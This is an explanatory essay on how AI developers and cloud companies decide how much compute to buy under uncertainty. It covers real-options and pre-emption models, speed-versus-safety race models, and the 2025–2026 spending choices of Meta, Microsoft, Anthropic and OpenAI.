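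Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected growing lead times to delay this until around 2035. The estimate uses rough averages, and build times vary widely. Colossus took 122 days to build, while Meta's Hyperion site was due to take four or five years. Training runs could keep growing for a year or two after total compute slowed, because companies could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

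The slowdown would be hard to detect by the end of 2026. At a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, $15 billion becomes about $49 billion in eighteen months, or about $33 billion if longer lead times have delayed growth by half a year by then. Estimates of one company's compute are too uncertain to distinguish these two outcomes with confidence, and prices and rental contracts add to the uncertainty. Heavy spending in 2026 would therefore not refute Epoch AI's argument. Most of it might even go to projects that companies approved before they knew the returns on earlier ones.

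The slowdown Epoch AI describes depends on investors waiting for the results of each step before they order the next. If each step takes three years, two steps in sequence take six, but an investor who orders the second step one year after the first finishes both in four. This saves two years, but the investor risks being committed to the second step when the first one disappoints. Long lead times make waiting for results take longer, so they also give investors a reason to overlap the steps.

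Meta's Hyperion is an example of such overlap. It is due in late 2029 or 2030, so Meta is committing to capacity years before it can know what the AI systems of 2028 will earn. Investors also see revenue figures throughout each step, not just at the end. When AI companies' revenue jumped in the first half of 2026, investors got new evidence of demand while the next data centres were still being built. Epoch AI accepts that its argument would weaken if investors found ways to judge returns without waiting for each deployment.

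Revenue from current AI is weak evidence about the return on ten times as much compute. Customers may pay well for today's programming assistants but much less for the next improvement. If a large increase in compute brought disappointing returns, investors would have good reason to pause and assess the results before ordering more, and long lead times would prolong the pause. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of research races, where periods of investment are separated by breaks that disappear if results arrive quickly enough.

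## How does competition change the decision to wait?

An investor with rivals can lose customers, sites and chips by waiting. In the compute example, waiting a year for reliable news was worth 45.5 and building at once was worth 45, assuming a late start cut the early-case payoff from 250 to 200. Suppose a rival builds during that year and signs up some of the customers, cutting the late starter's early-case payoff further, to 160. Waiting is then worth only 27.3 (half of 60, discounted at 10%), so the investor should build at once. If the rival also takes 40 from the early-case payoff of an investor who reserves land and chips while waiting, the value of that option falls from 49.1 to 30.9, which is also less than building at once.

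Building beats waiting when the chance of the early case exceeds about 50% without a rival, or about 39% with one. An investor who gives the early case a 20% chance still does better to wait, even with a rival, and expects to lose 18 by building at once.

### Why rivals build early

Economists call investing early to forestall a rival pre-emption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed it with two firms that can each adopt a new technology. The firm that adopts first earns extra profit until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt on the most profitable date for a leader, the other gains by adopting slightly sooner, which gives its rival a reason to adopt even earlier. This continues until the planned date is so early that leading is worth no more than following.

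Later models, known as option games, add an uncertain project value. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys these models and gives formulas for the value of leading and of following. The formulas can be applied to Pindyck's base case, in which a lone investor should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Suppose that two firms can each build one project, and that a second project would halve the income of the first. Let *V* be the value of the whole market to a sole owner, divided by the cost of one project.

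The calculation starts with the follower, which has nobody left to fear. It applies the lone investor's rule to its half of the market, so it builds when *V* reaches $4 and its half is worth $2. Until then, the two positions have these values:

follower: *V*²/16

leader: *V* − 1 − *V*²/8

Leading is worth the value of the whole market, minus the cost of building and the income the leader will lose when the follower arrives. Leading and following are worth the same when *V* is $1.33. Each firm would rather go second when *V* is lower and first when it is higher, so one of them builds as soon as *V* reaches $1.33.

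A leader guaranteed to go first would still wait until *V* reached $2, even knowing that a follower would invest at $4. With *V* at $1.33, that guaranteed right would be worth 22 cents. In the race, going first is worth 11 cents, the same as going second. With a volatility of 50% and a yearly cost of waiting of 30%, which probably fit AI compute better, a rival lowers the investment threshold from $1.46 to about $1.08, leaving very little of the value of waiting.

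A sudden jump in *V* can also lead both firms to build at the same time in a market with room for only one. If a surprising new AI system lifts *V* from below $1.33 to $3, for example, each firm wants to build first. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe simultaneous building as a mistake that neither firm wants but that happens with some probability.

Competition doesn't always produce a rush to invest. Fudenberg and Tirole find that two firms can both hold off and adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a study in which the leader invests somewhat later when there are three firms instead of two, because it expects to have the market to itself for a shorter time, but still sooner than a firm without rivals. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* considers firms that add capacity repeatedly as demand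 grows, as AI developers do. If demand is volatile enough, these firms invest together at the best date for society. Demand for AI is volatile, so the two-firm calculation may exaggerate the rush.

Competition can also push property developers to build at a bad time. Steven Grenadier built an option game in 1996 to explain why cities sometimes get a burst of new offices while rents are falling. Owners who have all been holding off can panic and start building in a downturn, because each fears that another will take the last tenants. Construction delays make the problem worse because the buildings open years after the owners order them.

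### When racing leads to overinvestment

To see what a race costs the industry, suppose two developers face the choice in the compute example. In the early case, each gets 220 if both build now and 200 if both wait. If only one builds now, it gets 280 and the one that waits gets 160. In the late case, the compute is worth 40, as before. The table gives one developer's expected gain.

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
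|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 | 60 |
| Wait a year | 27.3 | 45.5 |

Each developer does better by building now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and expect 30 each, although they would have expected 45.5 each if both had waited. Part of the incentive to build comes from taking value from the rival. In the early case, a developer that builds alone gets 80 more than if both had waited, while its rival gets 40 less.

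This is overinvestment in the strict sense, because the developers could have worked out beforehand that they were investing too much. It doesn't always lead to a loss. If AI comes early, both make 120, more than they would have made by waiting, so the race looks like good judgement.

The waste can be larger when one company takes nearly everything. Suppose five companies each spend 100 to compete for a single prize of 500. If their chances are equal, each expects to break even and the industry gains nothing, although one company could have earned the same 500 by spending 100. If each company instead believes it has a one-in-three chance, each expects a profit of about 67, but their estimates can't all be right because the chances add up to 167%.

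A race that lowers the companies' combined profit may still benefit customers. They get the service a year sooner, and they may pay less for it if the industry builds too much.

The argument depends on a large and lasting advantage for whoever is first. RAND, a US research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that keeps widening because the leader reinvests what its systems earn. Whether a lead lasts depends partly on whether a trailing company can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start can make rivals give up. A race is therefore most wasteful when the companies are close together and each still thinks it can win.

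Scarcity also makes waiting riskier. A developer that waits may find that a rival has taken the last large grid connection in a region or bought next year's chips. If sites and chips were plentiful, a late starter could still buy what it needed to compete.

If rivals can soon copy a new model, developers have less incentive to race, because the gap in payoff between building first and building second is smaller. Suppose that copying lowers the payoff of a developer that builds alone from 280 to 250 and raises the late starter's from 160 to 190. Waiting is then worth more than building whether the rival builds (40.9 against 30) or waits (45.5 against 45), so both developers wait.

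If the compute's resale value in the late case is 70 instead of 40, both developers still build, but each now expects 45, so they lose almost nothing by racing. Investors should therefore worry less about a race to build general-purpose data centres near big cities than about a race to build specialised training sites in remote places.

### When investors disagree

The two developers in the example share a forecast, but real investors disagree, and that disagreement can itself lead to building. If five investors put the chance of the early case at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 80%, their average is 24%. At those odds, a block of compute that costs 100 is worth about 90, so a single investor who held the average view would not build. But the most optimistic of the five values it at 208 and builds, and the other four cannot prevent this by refusing to take part.

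Pessimists can bet against a company by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is difficult, optimists set the share price, and wider disagreement raises it even when the average opinion stays the same.

Investors who expect slow AI progress have few good ways to bet on it. They can't short a half-built data centre, and they can rarely borrow shares in a private AI developer to sell short. An investor who expects AGI in 2050 could short a listed chip maker, but might have to pay to hold the position and bear losses for years before other investors agreed.

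Michael Harrison and David Kreps added resale to the argument in 1978. Suppose two investors both think a share is worth 100 today. They agree that next year's news will lead one of them to value it at 120 and the other at 80, but not on which of them will value it higher. Whoever owns the share can then keep it if they value it at 120, or sell it to the other investor for 120. Ignoring interest, each would pay 120 for it now, although neither thinks its future income is worth more than 100. A company whose shares sell for 120 instead of 100 can raise the same money with a sixth fewer new shares, and this cheaper funding lets it build more.

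Optimists may be right. The median revenue forecast of early 2025 turned out far too low, and investors who followed it would probably have built too little to meet demand. Still, the highest of five estimates is more likely to be too high than the average one, so the investor who holds it has good reason to ask why the other four are lower.

Lenders limit how much compute the optimists can buy. A lender earns only the agreed interest if AI comes early but shares in the loss if it comes late, so it looks first at what the compute would sell for in the late case. Whatever its own forecast, it might lend roughly 40 against a block of compute that costs 100. The optimist has to get the other 60 from shareholders or another business.

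Scarce supply is another limit. If the chip maker can deliver only one block this year, two optimists who each value it at 208 will bid up its price, and much of their expected profit will go to the chip maker. This limit lasts until suppliers respond to the high price by building more factories and power plants.

### Speed and safety

A developer in a race can also gain time by doing less to make its systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much teams mind losing. If it causes a disaster,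 everyone gets 0. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers *s* by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ points, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The price is one more point of risk if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

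*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time and expected 0.5.

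The table uses their formulas to show how the chance of disaster changes with the number of teams and with what they know.

| | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

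Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include dates, but beliefs about dates can change its inputs in two ways. First, a team that expects the race to end within months has little time to become more skilled, so skipping tests may be its only way to catch up. In the model, this corresponds to a lower μ, which reduces safety. Second, teams close to the finish probably know more about where they stand, which increases the danger further.

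*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total budget is spread across more firms, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

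Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and otherwise gives a prize of 40 to one of two equally matched racing firms. Each racer expects to lose 16, but a firm that drops out while the other continues expects to lose 30. Both would be better off if neither raced.

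More compute can make such a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it. With few firms, extra resources let each spend more on safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because rivals that find the commitment credible slow down too.

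Economists disagree about whether each additional competitor adds danger. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players push an unsafe activity closer to an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. The models' results are more consistent on the harm from having any rival than on the harm from having a fourth or fifth.

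Researchers also disagree about whether a greater danger would slow the race. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not. If a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, however large it is. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing and that the rival will keep racing regardless.

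In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the second assumption. In their model, two firms can see each other stop, and each wants to stop if the risk is high and the other also stops. Because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow, the race ends at a definite point. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, or do not trust each other to act rationally, they may race until disaster strikes. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did, but Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

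In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when AI capability is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader holds back until safety catches up. In between, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. If AI were improving faster, the same few months of secrecy would hide a bigger lead.

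The time between the arrival of an automated coder and that of top-expert-dominating AI matters, as well as when that period starts. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during this period. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to developing more capable AI. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower helps by giving safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

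In Gan's model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and adjusted the strength of competition in the model to match them, so only the figures for the common rule are results.

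The model's standard pace assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research. If the final stretch would last 36 months at that pace, the racing laboratories put only 33% of compute into capability research. If it would last 12 months or less, they put in 95%, the most the model allows. A shorter stretch concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure and improves safety less. In Gan's model, an early forecast alone does not raise the share spent on capability research. But forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development tend to predict both an early start and a short final stretch, and a laboratory that believes them has more reason to hurry.

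Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. If only one laboratory holds back, the effect is much smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory has far more at stake than a volunteer and many more people who can object, so the experiment is only weak evidence about companies. Still, it suggests that the developer in second place should be watched at least as closely as the leader.

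## How have AI developers and cloud companies chosen how much compute to buy?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the chief executives of Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic each said that a decision about compute rested partly on how soon they expected advanced AI, or the income from it. Meta was building capacity early, Microsoft had given up some sites, and Anthropic was buying less compute than its own forecast seemed to justify.

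### Meta builds for the earliest date

Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 October 2025 that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more years (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business, which uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In the worst case, it would slow new building until the business needed the capacity it had already built.

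In the earlier example, compute was worth 40 in the late case, and building at once was best only if the probability of the early case was above 54%. A better fallback use for the compute lowers that threshold. If the late-case value is 70, the probability need only exceed about 34%. If it covers the full cost of 100, building at once is best at any probability.

Zuckerberg said that Meta's core business could profitably use much more compute than it was getting. He credited better recommendation systems with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook that quarter. Susan Li, the finance chief, added that an advertising model using more compute and data had raised sales and other responses on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. These results show that Meta has uses for compute besides superintelligence, but they don't show how many billions of dollars' worth it could use this way. The first extra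 chips are more likely to be profitable in the core business than the last, because Meta will put the first ones to their best uses. If every chip were profitable there, the date of superintelligence would hardly affect how many Meta should buy.

The worst case is also more expensive than it sounds, because building more slowly reduces future spending but doesn't recover money already spent. If chips with a five-year life sit idle for two years, they lose 40% of that life.

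Land and buildings keep their value longer, and the plans Li described on the call relied more on this. She said Meta was preparing data-centre sites so that it could add capacity quickly in later years, and forming partnerships that gave it "option value". Both resemble the reservation in the compute example, so Meta was hedging more than Zuckerberg's phrase about front-loading suggests.

Meta's shares fell 11% the next day, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent spare chips to cloud customers, but Meta had no cloud service, so it would have had to use any spare chips mainly for its own products.

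Meta had expected capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, of $70 billion to $72 billion in 2025. By April 2026, it was planning to spend up to $145 billion that year. Li explained that Meta had underestimated how much compute it needed, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). Higher component prices also contributed, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026), and Zuckerberg conceded that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow. None of these reasons for spending more depended on superintelligence arriving sooner.

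### Microsoft gives up some sites

Microsoft, by contrast, stopped work on some data centres in the second half of 2024 and let go of sites it had planned to lease, some of which rivals took. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked Microsoft's chief executive about this in late 2025. Before the pause, SemiAnalysis had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but it later lowered that forecast to about 9.5.

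Nadella thought AI might be the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution, but he was wary of the idea that AGI was about to transform everything. He argued that companies have to reorganise their work before a technology raises economic growth. That took about 70 years in the Industrial Revolution, and he thought it might take 20 or 25 this time. His forecast is about economic effects and doesn't predict how capable AI will be in 2028.

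His stated reasons for the pause were more practical. He did not want Microsoft to host only OpenAI, because he expected the largest AI developers to build their own data centres eventually. He also did not want "massive scale of one generation" of chips, because each new generation from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, needs different power and cooling, and Microsoft would have to write off the old equipment over four or five years. Location mattered too, since European data rules can prevent a company from serving European customers from data centres in Texas.

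These reasons would hold even if Nadella knew when AGI would arrive. A buyer who expects better chips next year has a reason to wait, whatever the chips will be used for. A large site built for one customer is also hard to use for anything else. Zuckerberg and Nadella both considered fallback uses. Zuckerberg thought Meta's were good enough to justify building more, while Nadella gave up capacity that he thought lacked them.

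His forecast of slow change still affects how much the reasons matter to him. If he had expected AI to transform the economy by 2027, going without about 3 gigawatts of capacity would have looked much worse than owning some outdated chips.

The pause cost Microsoft business, much of which went to Oracle. Dylan Patel predicted that Oracle would grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027. In the weeks before the interview, Microsoft had also agreed to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies. Nadella saw no contradiction between pausing and renting, because Microsoft could now see the demand the rented chips would serve.

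In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (2026), Nadella answered "Not really" when asked whether Microsoft had underinvested. He said he had to divide compute between cloud customers, Microsoft's own software and its AI research, and could not commit most of it to one developer. But he also said Microsoft was short of supply and was turning away new AI laboratories that wanted to rent chips.

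Microsoft could evidently have sold more compute in 2026 than it had, but it is harder to judge whether the pause was a mistake. The missing gigawatts were due by 2028, not necessarily by 2026, and some would have been in places where Microsoft did not want them. Nadella, who was assessing his own decision, also called renting to AI laboratories "easy money" and did not want to depend on it.

### Anthropic's trillion-dollar example

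Anthropic's leaders have made some of the earliest forecasts in the industry, and the company has no older business to cover losses from its mistakes. Dario Amodei spoke of a "real dilemma" when he discussed this problem at a New York Times conference on 3 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

Data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide at least a year ahead how much compute it would need in 2027. Its annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $8 billion and $10 billion. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. He called the widening range of possibilities a "cone of uncertainty".

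Anthropic's rule was to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* (2025). Anthropic saw only a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worse than that. Like Bernanke's bad news principle, the rule focuses on bad outcomes, but for a different reason: a bankrupt company cannot profit from later good years.

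In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why he was not buying far more compute if he expected very powerful AI soon. Amodei expects AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work people do, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance that it would arrive within ten.

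Amodei was less sure when the revenue would arrive. He thought trillions of dollars a year might follow in one or two years, or at a stretch five. Combining his longest estimates would put that revenue in early 2034, although he found it hard to imagine it arriving after 2030.

Amodei used Anthropic as an example. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if growth were fivefold, or if tenfold growth came a year late.

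The last two errors are far worse than the first. Fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion at the end of 2027, and a year's delay would leave it at $100 billion. The $800 billion case is less clear than Amodei suggests, because revenue still growing tenfold a year would pass $1 trillion about five weeks later. The shortfall would bankrupt Anthropic only if growth had slowed and nobody would lend it the difference. In his example, the company also spends $1 trillion on compute to earn $1 trillion, so it would make no profit even if its forecast were right.

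Later in the conversation, Amodei described a healthier business that spends $100 billion on compute. Half of the compute goes to research, and the other half serves customers who pay $150 billion. The table applies those proportions to his earlier example. It shows revenue minus the cost of compute, in billions of dollars a year, excluding staff and other costs. Revenue is limited to what half of the compute can serve.

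| What customers would pay for | Buy $1,000bn of compute | Buy $667bn | Buy $300bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn (tenfold growth) | 0 | +333 | +150 |
| $800bn | −200 | +133 | +150 |
| $250bn (fivefold growth) | −750 | −417 | −50 |
| $100bn (growth a year late) | −900 | −567 | −200 |

Buying $300 billion of compute instead of $667 billion gives up $183 billion a year in the best case, but it cuts the loss from a year's delay from $567 billion to $200 billion. Amodei described a similar choice, in which Anthropic would buy enough compute to support revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions, and accept that it might have to turn customers away. If demand was high, Anthropic could also move some compute from research to customers, which would make the smaller purchase better than the table shows.

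Amodei applied the same reasoning to the arrival date. Suppose Anthropic ordered $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and the country of geniuses came in mid-2028. If it paid in equal instalments over five years, it would owe $2 trillion before the AI it was counting on existed. A forecast that misses AGI by one year would be impressively accurate by the standards of this field, yet it would bankrupt the company. So would a correct forecast of the arrival date if customers took an extra year to start paying. (Amodei pointed out that nobody could manufacture that much compute anyway.)

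Patel objected that a country of geniuses could start its own companies or improve AI itself, so it would not have to wait for cautious customers. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, with each further increase in compute bringing less improvement. He asked what Anthropic would gain from buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. Patel made the argument for pre-emption, saying that Anthropic would gain a lot if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but thought the buyer might go bankrupt before benefiting from it.

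Patel also objected that Anthropic seemed to be buying too little compute even for the latest of Amodei's dates. In reply, Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So the industry as a whole could be preparing for an early date even though no single company could afford to. But Amodei was extrapolating a trend, and companies had not yet ordered most of that capacity.

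### What changed at Anthropic during 2026

Anthropic was already short of compute when Amodei explained his caution. Claude Code had become so popular that the company limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Anthropic then began signing dozens of contracts.

In May 2026 Amodei told a developers' conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen 80-fold, VentureBeat reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, explains that this was an annualised rate for revenue and usage in the first quarter, so the actual increase was far smaller than his title implies. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter, while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7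 times what Anthropic had planned for.

That spring Anthropic rented the entire Colossus 1 data centre from Elon Musk. It also agreed to take five gigawatts of computing capacity through Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and up to five more from Amazon.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), published on 26 October 2026, that it had consistently had more demand than compute and had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That schedule implies that between late 2024 and mid-2025, Anthropic chose much of the compute it would use in the second quarter of 2026. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

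Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made its first operating profit. Anthropic links the rise to buying compute in advance, because the amount was already fixed when demand jumped. Amodei had told Patel in February that AI companies make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

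A change in Amodei's public forecast does not seem to explain these contracts, because the forecast had changed little since his warning. In February, when he was explaining why he would not buy more compute, his forecast was already very early. In September he called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, which gives little reason to buy more compute.

Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion over the next three months and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $67 billion a year, well above the $50 billion that Amodei had mentioned as a high outcome for 2026.

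Anthropic's purchase commitments have grown roughly in step with its revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that its minimum commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. They were about six times annualised revenue on both dates. This is consistent with a company adjusting its orders to its sales, though two dates are too few to establish a rule.

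Anthropic could also raise far more money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. In October, banks and private lenders arranged another $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. The share sale and a private placement would bring in $84.6 billion at the middle of the price range Anthropic set in November. Much of this finance probably depended on the company's revenue, since it could not have borrowed or sold shares on such terms if it had grown only as slowly as its own low forecast.

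Anthropic's beliefs about future AI still influenced what it used its compute for. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of improving AI. A company that expected slow progress would have less reason to spend so much this way. But Anthropic already expected rapid progress before 2026, so this belief explains what the compute was for better than it explains why purchases suddenly grew.

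By November Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion. That is compatible with Amodei's earlier caution, because he had refused to spend $1 trillion *a year*. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027, which is about a fourteenth of the annual spending he ruled out and close to the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Much of the rest is due over a period that runs to 2045.

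Anthropic is taking a larger risk with its compute bills after 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. If compute stays at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $178 billion a year to support that spending.

In December 2025 Amodei had warned that companies could overextend themselves if they needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic would have had to grow at least twentyfold to make that much. Less than a year later, $178 billion was only 2.6 times its revenue. Whether the new contracts still pass the 10th-percentile test depends on how likely Anthropic now thinks slow growth is. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Understanding AI warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand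 is close to its limit.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave several totals for Anthropic's commitments. Most of the difference comes from what each one counts.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | at least $518bn | deals with six partners in a confidential draft |
| 26 October | $782–807bn | journalists' sums of the deals named in the public prospectus, including upper limits and estimates |
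| early November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total, running to 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

The $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* is the sum of $161.2 billion for equipment leased through Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Without xAI and AMD, the remaining amounts also add up to about 80% of the total.

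The second set of figures includes more deals and raises the total from $518 billion to between $782 billion and $807 billion. About $53 billion of the increase comes from larger amounts for Google, Microsoft and Musk's company. Another $86 billion is for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, which Reuters had not counted. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is an estimate for Google-designed chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

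Anthropic left its own total blank in the October version of the prospectus, so IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating $807 billion as a measure of fixed liabilities. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that some of the agreements were conditional, so the final bill could be lower.

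UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, gives a narrower total of $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion of agreements and the same $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. It dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with the $55 billion of minimum purchases on that date, so the agreements probably came later.

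Anthropic supplied the missing figure in early November: $895.4 billion, which UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) also reports. This total covers a longer period than the journalists' sums and includes contracts that the October prospectus had not described. A few new or revised contracts could account for the further $5.5 billion in the 10 November figure. Most of the apparent rise from $518 billion to $901 billion in six weeks therefore came from fuller counting, though Anthropic also enlarged some of its contracts.

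### OpenAI and the four largest spenders

OpenAI's announcements were larger and less firm. By the start of November 2025, it had announced infrastructure deals worth about $1 trillion with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and Broadcom, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Days later, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He argued that OpenAI was more likely to suffer from too little compute than from too much, roughly the opposite of Amodei's view.

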